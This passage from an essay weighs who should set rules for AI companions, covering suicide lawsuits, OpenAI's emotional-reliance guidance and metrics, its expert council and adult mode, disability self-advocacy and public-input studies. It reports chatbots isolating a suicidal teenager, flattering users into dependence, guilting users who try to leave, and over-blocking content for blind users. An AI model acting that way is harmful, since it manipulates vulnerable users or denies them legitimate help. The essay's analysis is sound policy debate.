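Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, taking the mother's allegations as true, as judges do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case. She allowed the mother to treat the app as a product with a defective design, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families, on undisclosed terms, so no jury examined the mother's allegations.

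Early in 2026, a court gathered the mental health cases against OpenAI into a single California proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen more complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of those private plaintiffs, says that one case concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

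The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The main charge fits the case for user choice quite well, since Mill approved of warning labels and a customer misled about a risk has not made an informed decision. A wrongful-death suit over defective design goes further, because it implies the company should have built the product differently even for customers who had read the warning.

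The chat transcripts are better evidence of harm from AI companions than the number of deaths. If the Raine complaint quotes them fairly, they show a chatbot steering a boy away from people who might have saved him, and a reader can tell that this was wrong without a comparison group. Eleven deaths cannot show that companions raise the suicide rate. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so 800 million ChatGPT users would have roughly 70,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of those people would have been talking to it in their last weeks.

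### How clinicians shaped OpenAI's rules

The experts who helped with the October 2025 changes to ChatGPT came from the Global Physician Network, OpenAI's pool of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists with experience in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated different models' replies, or gave general advice.

OpenAI began with a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing worrying conversations and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the company's definitions. For emotional reliance, the guide separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as a user bonding only with the model "at the expense of real-world relationships", or neglecting their own welfare or duties because of it. Under this definition, talking to ChatGPT every night is a problem only if the person gives up something important for it. In OpenAI's published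 example, a user prefers talking to AIs to talking to people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is meant to add to what people offer, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier.

OpenAI then trained the model on this guidance and reported three results for emotional reliance:

| What OpenAI measured | Older model in the comparison | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
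| Replies in recent real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer fell short of the guide |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in hard test conversations (507 in the sample) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard test conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% complied, up from 50% |

The most impressive result came from OpenAI's automated test, in which the failure rate fell 95%, from 49.3% before the update to 2.4% after it. Clinicians found a much smaller fall of 42% in undesired replies, so the new model still gave more than half as many as GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different older models, so the gap does not prove that the automated grader was lenient. But OpenAI built the automated test around cases its existing models were failing, which made a large improvement easier to achieve.

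All three results describe the model's replies. A reply can follow the guide perfectly and still leave the user as lonely as before, or annoyed enough to move to another app. Finding out whether users' lives improved would require trials or long-term studies, and OpenAI did not report any here.

Clinicians also disagreed with each other. When they judged whether replies about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If they had labeled half of the replies undesirable at random, they would still have agreed 50% of the time. Adjusted for this, their agreement would be about 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it would be lower if one verdict was much more common than the other. This level of agreement is enough to catch bad replies on average, but a user who thinks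 a particular refusal was wrong might well find a clinician who agrees.

The estimate that 0.15% of weekly users may have heightened attachment is also uncertain. OpenAI found possible signs of it in 0.03% of messages and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the results for something so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users without heightened attachment, those errors alone would amount to about 0.1% of all users, or about two-thirds of the published share. The detector could also miss people who are attached but never say so.

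Despite these weaknesses, the clinicians' work has had lasting effects. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It also confirmed that it moves sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, a practice GPT-4o's supporters had complained about that September.

Even when clinicians give guidance, the product may not follow it. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which are the ones heavy users tend to have. By October it reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A year later, Common Sense Media found that safeguards in the teenage version of ChatGPT were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Independent experts are useful for checking whether safeguards work, even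 to someone who would never let them write the rules.

### The Expert Council and "adult mode"

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside researchers to advise it on healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI kept the final say, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

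OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026. When the company briefed the council in January, the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

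The council's objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to technology. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the council has eight members, though OpenAI's page now lists six. Of those six, David Mohr studies how technology can treat depression and anxiety, and Tracy Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games for mental health.

Data on OpenAI's age-detection system supported the worry about minors. At one point, the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be perfect.

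In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). The company planned long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. As of December 2026, the latest report on the feature's status is Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from September, which gives no launch date and says that ChatGPT still restricts erotic content.

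The council could only advise OpenAI. With a veto, it could have ended the plan in January. OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two more months, and by the time it stopped, other people had objected too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission, and that engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output. Investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and The Next Web thinks their objection may have been decisive. The council got the result it wanted, but this does not show that OpenAI would have stopped on its advice alone.

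Expert advice seems to have had a clearer effect on smaller matters. Individual council members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents whose child may be in distress. The council and the physician network also worked on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI can notify if the user may need support. Because the feature is optional, it adds protection without overriding anyone's choice.

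The council's two objections to adult mode also differ in how much they would limit adults' choices. Keeping erotica from minors is not paternalism toward adults, and a reliable age check would resolve that concern. The worry about emotional dependence would remain even with a perfect check, and it needs a stronger justification because it applies to adults who want the feature. By deciding to do research first, OpenAI accepted the burden of proof, much as drug makers must under regulation, but OpenAI will also judge the results.

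### Whether experts can weigh a benefit

Suppose researchers established that talking to an AI companion every night raises the chance of losing a close friend within a year from 10% to 15%. A widower who sleeps properly for the first time since his wife died might accept that risk, while a student who has just moved to a new city might not. The researchers would know the size of the risk better than either of them, but they would have no special training in judging how much a night's sleep is worth. In 1973, the medical ethicist Robert Veatch used the term "generalization of expertise" for the mistake of assuming that someone with technical knowledge of a subject also has special authority over the value judgments in it.

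The definition of emotional reliance already includes such judgments. To say that someone is attached to a model "at the expense of" other relationships, a clinician needs some idea of how much human company a good life should contain. A hermit and a mother of four would disagree about how much, and neither would be making a medical error. Some of the clinicians' disagreement over ChatGPT's replies may be of this kind.

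Not all professionals side with the critics. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), the psychologists Michael Inzlicht and Paul Bloom and two colleagues argued that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives, partly because a model can offer them without some human biases. They also acknowledged serious pitfalls. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led research that found short-term relief from loneliness among companion users, and other research on how companion apps manipulate people who try to say goodbye. Advice to follow the experts therefore needs to specify which experts and on which question.

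Clinicians also see an unrepresentative group of people. In 1984 Patricia and Jacob Cohen described the clinician's illusion, in which clinicians tend to think an illness is more persistent than it usually is because the patients who stay ill longest take up most of their time. A psychiatrist who meets companion users only after a breakdown could make a similar mistake. People whom a companion helped through a bad night have no reason to visit a clinic or hire a lawyer. Claypool mentions a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey cannot establish that they were right, but deaths are much easier to count than suicides that did not happen. Researchers who study whole populations can avoid the illusion, so their evidence should carry more weight than case reports.

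Critics can accept all of this and still defend firm limits in some cases. Nearly everyone, including companion users, thinks it is bad for a chatbot to persuade a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his family. The remaining questions are largely factual, such as how to recognize someone at risk and which replies make things worse, and clinicians know more about both than most users do.

Expert critics also have relevant training when consent is in doubt. Feinberg's right to make one's own mistakes covers only choices that are voluntary enough, and a choice made during a manic episode may not be. A clinician would normally examine the patient before deciding, but ChatGPT has only the text, so a rule for these cases will sometimes restrict people who are well. Such a restriction is easier to accept when it is a suggestion to rest and call someone than when it ends a relationship the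 person values.

A forty-year-old may have thought about emotional dependence and still want a devoted AI partner. A clinician can say how often such relationships go badly and what signs to look out for, and the person would be foolish to ignore that advice. To justify a root-level rule that refuses everyone like this, critics would need good evidence of serious harm and would have to persuade people that preventing it is worth the loss to users who would not be harmed. Their expertise helps with the evidence but gives them no special authority to decide whether preventing the harm justifies that loss.

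## The case from disability self-advocacy

The self-advocacy movement grew out of disabled people's decades of arguments with experts who made decisions for them. It holds that disabled people should speak and decide for themselves instead of leaving it to relatives or professionals. Some users of AI companions now appeal to this principle, especially those who say that a model helps them manage a disability. The movement's central demand is that disabled people share in making the rules, and neither a settings menu nor a panel of clinicians lets them do that.

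### "Nothing about us without us"

In the early 1960s, a California agency refused to pay for Ed Roberts to go to university because a counselor thought he would never be able to work. Polio had paralyzed him from the neck down, and he slept in an iron lung. Roberts fought the decision and won. He studied at Berkeley, where he lived in the campus hospital. In 1972 he helped found the Center for Independent Living, where disabled people ran the services they used, and in 1975 he became head of the agency that had refused to fund him.

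In 1973 a group of people with intellectual disabilities from Oregon attended a conference in British Columbia meant for people like them. They thought professionals had too much control of it. The next year they held their own conference and named their group People First, because they wanted others to see the person before the diagnosis.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network began in the United States in 2006, when parents and researchers led the best-known autism charities. In December 2007 it campaigned against a New York University clinic's advertisements, which were written as ransom notes from autism, as if it had kidnapped a child. The clinic withdrew them that month.

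Charlton (1998) writes in *Nothing About Us Without Us* that he first heard the movement's slogan in 1993, on a visit to South Africa. William Rowland and Michael Masutha, who both helped lead the organization Disabled People South Africa, each used it. They had heard it from an Eastern European at an international conference.

The parents and charities usually meant well, and many had built services when governments offered none. But a mother choosing a home for her adult son may care most about his safety, while he may care most about whether his girlfriend can stay the night. Self-advocates objected that officials consulted only people like the mother.

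### The duty to consult

The UN's disability convention, which appears in the General Assembly's *Final report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2006), turned the slogan into a legal duty. Article 4(3) requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organizations, in decisions that concern them.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a group of experts, monitors the convention and publishes its interpretations as "general comments". In *General comment No. 7* (2018), it tells governments to consult the organizations early, before approving a law or policy, and to explain afterward how they took the organizations' views into account. An authority that thinks it need not consult has to prove that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately.

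The committee also separates organizations *of* disabled people from organizations *for* them. Disabled people must lead and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of its members. The second kind provides services or speaks on disabled people's behalf, and its interests may conflict with theirs. ENIL, the European Network on Independent Living, welcomed the comment partly because it settles which groups may claim to be organizations of disabled people. Relatives' groups still have a role, but the committee wants them to help disabled people take control of their own lives.

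The #keep4o movement would probably not qualify as an organization of disabled people, because it formed to save a product and nothing ensures that disabled people run it. Many of its members do say they are disabled, and its informality would not disqualify it, since governments should not make groups register before consulting them. Its opponents would not qualify either, since Public Citizen is a consumer group and the American Psychological Association represents a profession. When OpenAI announced its October 2025 changes on emotional reliance, it credited mental health experts and mentioned no organization run by disabled people.

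Disabled people can be missing from a company's safety work even when its staff consider other groups. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company. One safety analyst said that testers looked at gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". One manager's team aimed for 10% of participants in its user research to be disabled, which means two people in a study of 20, whatever their disabilities. Another employee wanted to study colleagues who used assistive technology, but the team had moved on by the time approval came.

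### Support instead of a guardian

Article 12 of the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* concerns decisions about a person's own life. It gives disabled people legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognizes, on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life". Governments must provide access to any support a person needs to use that capacity.

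The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. This skill varies from person to person, and the committee argues that lacking it never justifies taking away someone's right to decide. It therefore wants governments to replace guardianship with supported decision-making.

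| | Guardianship | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The guardian | The disabled person |
| Who picks the helper | Often a court, even against the person's will | The disabled person |
| What guides the helper | The person's supposed best interests | The person's own will and preferences |
| Who can end the arrangement | Usually a court | The disabled person, at any time |

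Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability pays for a companion app and talks to it for three hours a night. A guardian who thought this was bad for her could cancel the subscription. A supporter would go through the bill with her, explain in plain language that the company wants her to keep paying, and ask whether she misses her Thursday choir, but would let her decide whether to continue. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee asks for the best interpretation of their will rather than a judgment about what would be good for them.

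People can also arrange support in advance. A man with bipolar disorder could decide while he is well which signs of mania a chatbot should watch for and whom it should contact. The committee says that he, not an assessor, should choose when such a plan takes effect. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature is partly similar because the adult picks the contact, although OpenAI decides when to notify that person.

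The committee goes much further than Feinberg, who protected only choices that were voluntary enough. It rejects even a test of whether someone can understand and weigh a particular decision, because authorities apply such tests mainly to disabled people and nobody can reliably assess how another person's mind works. It also says that governments must respect a person's autonomy in a crisis. Applied to chatbots, this would mean that ChatGPT could advise the sleepless user to rest but should look up the flight to Iceland if asked again.

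Many governments and psychiatrists think ending substitute decision-making would abandon people when they most need help, and Canada reserved the right to keep the practice when it ratified the convention. The committee has kept its position, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025). But someone can accept supported decision-making as the normal approach for adults without agreeing that it should have no exceptions.

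### Dignity of risk

Freedom to choose is worth less if others have already removed every option that might go wrong. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the standard term of its time, Perske (1972) described growing interest in Denmark and Sweden in letting people with intellectual disabilities take ordinary risks. He argued that shielding them from all risk damages their dignity and development and lowers them in other people's eyes.

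According to *40 Big Ideas*, a University of Minnesota retrospective, Perske thought the services of his day existed largely to protect and watch people, and could smother them emotionally. Family Advocacy, an Australian organization, quotes his conclusion that there can be "a dehumanising indignity in safety". He asked for only a "fair and prudent" share of risk, suited to what the person could do.

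The emotional risks of AI companions can be compared to those other adults take when they fall for unsuitable partners or rely on friends who let them down. A care home that banned companion apps for residents while its staff used them at home would be denying residents a risk that others are allowed to take.

Perske's argument has less force against "Respect real-world ties", because OpenAI applies that rule to everyone. It has more force against measures that respond to signs of distress, such as OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to a different model. People with mental health conditions are likely to trigger these measures more often, so they lose more choices than other users do.

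Garland-Thomson's *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk* (2022) returns to Perske's essay and calls for humility in medical predictions about how patients' lives will go, particularly those of disabled people. Roberts's counselor, who was wrongly certain that he would never work, is an example of why that humility is needed.

### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a listener's prejudice leads them to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. One of her main examples is the white jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite good evidence that he is telling the truth.

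Psychiatric staff sometimes record a patient's complaint about the ward as a symptom. A disabled person's account of using an AI companion can be dismissed in a similar way. An autistic woman might say that talking to her companion calms her enough to phone her landlord. Someone who assumes that autistic people cannot judge their own relationships may take this as a sign of dependence without asking whether she made the call.

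Doubting a disabled user's account can still be fair, because any user, disabled or not, may be unable to notice a slow harm, as with Vioxx. To check for prejudice, critics can ask themselves whether they would doubt the same statement from someone without a diagnosis.

Heavy users without a disability can also suffer this kind of injustice, for example if people assume that anyone fond of a chatbot must be deluded. Fricker calls the injustice incidental when the prejudice does not affect other areas of a person's life, as racism does. Correcting it would mean giving these users a fair hearing, after which the critic might still conclude that the users are wrong.

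### GPT-4o as an accessibility aid

Duchesne and Xu (December 2025) tried to show in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* that disabled users had the most to lose. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware, whose attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. They declared a conflict of interest because both belong to the #keep4o movement and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, and they invited readers to check their work for bias.

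The survey recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag on X and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Some advertisements described it as being about "accessibility impacts". After screening, 645 responses remained, 549 of them from current or former GPT-4o users. About 65% of those users reported a disability or health condition.

Among the users with a condition, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid. Of 78 autistic users, 87% said they could communicate with it naturally, without "translating" themselves. Current users with a condition reported an average rise of 4.1 points on a ten-point scale in their functioning and wellbeing while they had stable access to the model, compared with 3.1 points for those without a condition. Of current users with a condition, 55% said they had lost support at a critical moment because of worries about OpenAI switching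 them to another model, compared with 35% of other current users.

Duchesne and Xu consider that last gap strong evidence that OpenAI's policy disadvantages disabled people. It is evidence about the people who answered, but people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to read a complaints forum, and Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that the results do not generalize to the average ChatGPT user.

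The wellbeing scores also rely on a remembered baseline, which is a weak substitute for a measured one. Duchesne and Xu's respondents had to recall how they felt before GPT-4o, and did so during a campaign to save it. Duchesne and Xu fairly criticize research by OpenAI and MIT for not measuring people's wellbeing before they started using AI, but their own study lacks that measurement too.

They also compare GPT-4o's benefits with those of antidepressants, which goes well beyond their data. How much people relied on the model for accessibility explained 8.4% of the variation in reported improvement. Antidepressant trials randomly assign people to a drug or a placebo, whereas in this study the people who felt much better may have been more willing to call the model essential.

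The survey probably also overstates how hard GPT-4o is to replace. Of current users with a condition who had looked for an alternative, 94.5% had not found an adequate one. But people who found one may have stopped using GPT-4o, which would exclude them from this figure. Among 47 former users who had relied on it mainly for accessibility, about a third had found something suitable.

Respondents without a condition rated their lives after August 2025, when access to the model became unreliable, lower than before they had used it. Their ratings had risen by about 3 points and then fell by 3.8. The movement would blame OpenAI for the drop, while an expert critic could call it a sign of dependence.

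In early February 2026, shortly before OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT, Duchesne and Xu sent a second survey to disabled people who had used it as an accessibility aid. Half of them, 110 people, replied. Three-quarters said their human connections had improved while they had stable access, and one person said theirs had worsened. OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is meant to prevent the opposite effect, though these answers come from the same loyal group.

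Duchesne and Xu also asked what people would accept in place of the switching. Of those asked, 94% would accept signing a waiver, 62% unobtrusive safety messages and 56% educational courses, but only 18% would accept escalation to a human. Most would therefore accept a warning if they could continue afterward, which is close to supported decision-making.

Despite its weaknesses, the survey points to a plausible loss that OpenAI could investigate. Someone who depends on predictable replies to organize their thoughts may find a sudden change of model much harder than someone who mainly liked the old model's jokes.

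### A broader survey of disabled AI users

For *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group on behalf of the American Foundation for the Blind. Between July and October 2025, 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled American adults who used AI completed the survey. Nineteen disability organizations helped shape the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

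The survey dealt mainly with everyday tools, barriers to learning about AI, automated job tests and privacy, and did not cover companionship. The closest topic was therapy, which 8.8% of disabled and 7.2% of non-disabled participants had tried with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who chats with an AI companion every night may not think of it as therapy, so these figures cannot be used to estimate companion use.

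The therapy answers are still a useful check on the #keep4o survey. Among people who had tried both human and AI therapy, 43% found AI less helpful and 29% found it more helpful. By contrast, in Duchesne and Xu's second survey, 47% of the 75 people who answered a similar question said GPT-4o had helped them and therapy had not.

Silverman and colleagues heard from one disabled participant who felt less judged by a bot and found it "liberating". Four others described safety problems, including a chatbot that suggested dieting to someone with an eating disorder. When another participant vented about chronic illness, the bot asked whether they had heard of the death positivity movement.

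Only nine of the 1,735 participants reported an intellectual disability, and 72% had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey barely reached the people People First represents, even though disability organizations helped design it. Neither survey can show how many disabled people use AI companions, or whether they benefit more than other users do.

### Heavy users who are not disabled

Heavy use of an AI companion does not in itself make someone disabled. The convention covers people with long-term impairments that, together with the barriers around them, may hinder their participation in society, including many autistic people. It does not cover a widower who talks to a companion because his house is quiet, unless he also has such an impairment. He can still appeal to Mill and Feinberg, and people may still dismiss his word unfairly, but he has no claim to the consultation that governments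 owe disabled people.

But a rule for everyone also binds disabled users, and the duty to consult extends to measures that affect them indirectly. A safety analyst told Moharana and colleagues about a tool that described images to blind people. Its filter blocked inappropriate content, so blind users could not get descriptions of pictures that sighted users could view. The analyst thought equal access should come before the safety policy in this case.

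A ban on companion features is less clearly unequal, since it removes the same features for everyone. But a person who finds most human conversation exhausting could lose more than someone with an easy social life. The company would need to ask disabled users to learn how large that difference is.

### A supporter with something to sell

AI companions can fall within the scope of disability rights even though companies sell them, since companies sell wheelchairs and hearing aids too. The commercial interest matters more if a company presents a companion as support for people's decisions. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants people to be able to choose and dismiss their supporters, and outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who goes against the person's wishes. A user can choose a companion and leave it, but the company can change the companion's instructions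 at any time and may earn more if the user stays.

The committee also wants people protected from undue influence, including deception and manipulation, as long as that protection respects their "right to take risks and make mistakes". Disability rights therefore don't justify an app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye. A rule against that tactic would protect a user's decision to leave, but banning affection the user has asked for would override their choice.

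A company that cites its disabled customers when lobbying against a law has much the same conflict of interest as an organization that speaks for disabled people. Legislators can hear from those customers directly, through organizations the customers run themselves.

### Consultation without a veto

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says governments must give priority to the views of disabled people's organizations on matters that directly concern them, and must explain their decisions. This is less than a veto, which is one possible reading of "nothing about us without us." The committee mentions "delegated power and citizen control" among the areas that consultation should reach, but it describes no procedure by which an organization could stop a decision, so in practice these organizations can only advise and receive an explanation.

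The duty to consult falls on governments, and the United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. The European Union has ratified it, so it would have to consult disabled people's organizations about a law on AI companions that affected disabled people. OpenAI has no such duty, but it could still show organizations such as the Autistic Self Advocacy Network a plain-language draft of its next rule on relationships before final approval, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of their advice.

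Those organizations might not take the side of the #keep4o movement. Silverman and colleagues recommend that designers train therapy chatbots to avoid language that may encourage self-harm, and that chatbots unable to give accurate information refer people to human providers. Most of Duchesne and Xu's respondents wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available permanently and to let them accept the risk themselves.

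## The case for deciding together: participatory design and public input

Supporters of a shared process think that users' knowledge of how much they value their conversations with an AI companion doesn't entitle them to set the rules alone, and neither does a psychologist's knowledge of what tends to happen to such users over a year. They would bring users, professionals and often the general public into one procedure, and ask everyone to accept the result because the procedure was fair.

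Participatory design, in which the people who will live with a technology share decisions about how to build it, began with Scandinavian trade unions.

### The Scandinavian union projects

In the early 1970s, Norwegian factories were introducing computers to plan production, and the Iron and Metal Workers' Union wanted to know how this would affect its members. It started a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent object-oriented programming. Nygaard's team first planned to write research reports, but local union members had little use for them. The team then decided to judge the project only by what the unions did with what they learned. Members studied the systems in their own factories, using course books written for them, and drew up demands.

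Unions then began bargaining for "data agreements" in 1974. Employers had to explain planned computer systems in terms that non-specialists could understand, and workers could elect a "data shop steward" to deal with new technology. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. At a Swedish locomotive repair shop, for example, the union set up its own group to examine a planning system that management wanted.

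The researchers worked for the unions because they believed employers and workers wanted different things, and that talking alone would not settle the conflict. A machinist at a design meeting faced managers who could proceed without his agreement, and consultants who worked for those managers and had written the only description of the system. He could object, but he could hardly show that a different system was possible. The union could threaten a dispute on his behalf and provide him with experts of his own.

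Even with good agreements, the unions mostly chose among products that vendors had designed for managers. The UTOPIA project (1981 to 1985) therefore tried to build an alternative. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on tools for the typographers who laid out newspaper pages. Because the typographers could not judge a technical specification, the team built mock-ups from plywood, paper and slides so that the typographers could act out a day's work. One cardboard box was labeled "desktop laser printer", a machine hardly anyone had seen at the time. The results were used in a commercial system that the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested.

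That system never spread far, but companies around the world now use its methods, such as mock-ups and user workshops, usually without involving a union.

AI companion users have no union and cannot strike. They can cancel subscriptions and complain in public, which brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 but did not prevent its removal in February 2026. A data agreement between a union and an employer would have bound the employer both times.

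### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in rebuilding poor neighborhoods, thought officials used the word "participation" for almost anything. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted what they called participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens held.

The two lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called degrees of tokenism. In consultation, officials ask for people's views but promise nothing about using them. In placation, a few people get seats on a committee, but officials still judge whether their advice is sound or practical. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs. In partnership, they share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. In delegated power,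 they hold a majority or a veto, and in citizen control, they run the program.

The therapy rung is relevant to AI companions. Arnstein describes a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to a local agency, which invited him to childcare sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital. A company would be doing something similar if it answered every complaint about a lost companion with advice on healthy attachment.

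She also observed that partnership works best when citizens have an organized base and the money to hire and fire their own lawyers and technicians. The Norwegian metalworkers had reached much the same conclusion.

The ladder measures how much power people have over a decision. It doesn't measure whether the decision is good, since a neighborhood in full control can still build a bad road. But the ladder is useful for checking a company's claim that the public helped write its rules.

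### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In February 2025, OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and that early findings had informed some changes. That August, it reported a fuller attempt to gather public input in *Collective alignment* (2025), which opens with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone.

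The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt they saw four replies, three written by a model to represent different opinions and one from GPT-4o. They ranked the replies, explained the ranking, and scored some ready-made criteria, to which they could add their own.

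Hardly anyone would read the whole Model Spec for a survey, so OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four replies by the Spec's rules and compared the results with these rankings. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

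The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. It measures agreement with one model's interpretation of a document that leaves much open, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might interpret it differently. The ranker was also trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

OpenAI then looked for changes that would close the gaps. In one method, a reasoning model proposed amendments and tested whether they made the ranker agree with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

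The proposals then went to internal review. Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report these outcomes:

| What many participants favored | OpenAI's decision | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted as a clarification | The rule now applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
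| More political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product work needed |

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the political clarification. It also has a sample in which the model writes a paragraph against conversion therapy, with a note that the model may criticize pseudoscientific practices. This sample matches another gap in the survey and may have come from the survey.

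OpenAI adopted the proposal that fitted its existing principles and held back the two that would have loosened a restriction. When it published the results, it also said that changes were less likely to succeed the more authority a rule had, "especially at the platform-level", which was then the highest level in the Spec. The root level now ranks highest, so root-level rules about companionship are among those that public input of this sort is least likely to change.

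### The missing trade-off

Participants ranked the replies to each prompt without having to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI illustrates this problem with erotica, which participants assessed "without considering children's safety or emotional reliance".

Five months later, OpenAI's expert council considered both and unanimously objected to the company's plan for adult mode. The survey participants and the council had answered different questions, so the objection doesn't show that the public and the experts disagreed. After learning how many minors could pass as adults, some participants who liked a steamy reply for an adult might have opposed the feature, while others might have supported it anyway, and the survey responses don't distinguish between them.

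The study also came too early to test OpenAI's main companion rule, "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI added in October 2025, two months after publishing the results. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompts drew on twelve principles from the February 2025 version of the Spec. Of these, "Be empathetic" and the rule on erotica were the closest to companionship.

Participants did not review the final proposals, so nobody confirmed that OpenAI had understood them correctly. The company admits that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. Its reviewers weighed public preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey had not covered. Reviewers may have good reasons to depart from a survey, but here the same company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the decision.

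### Criteria in the public's own words

The follow-up dataset, CoVal, is meant to record why people preferred one reply to another. It uses the criteria that participants in the same study rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, it contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For example, on a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because they were highly rated and compatible with each other. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the people surveyed.

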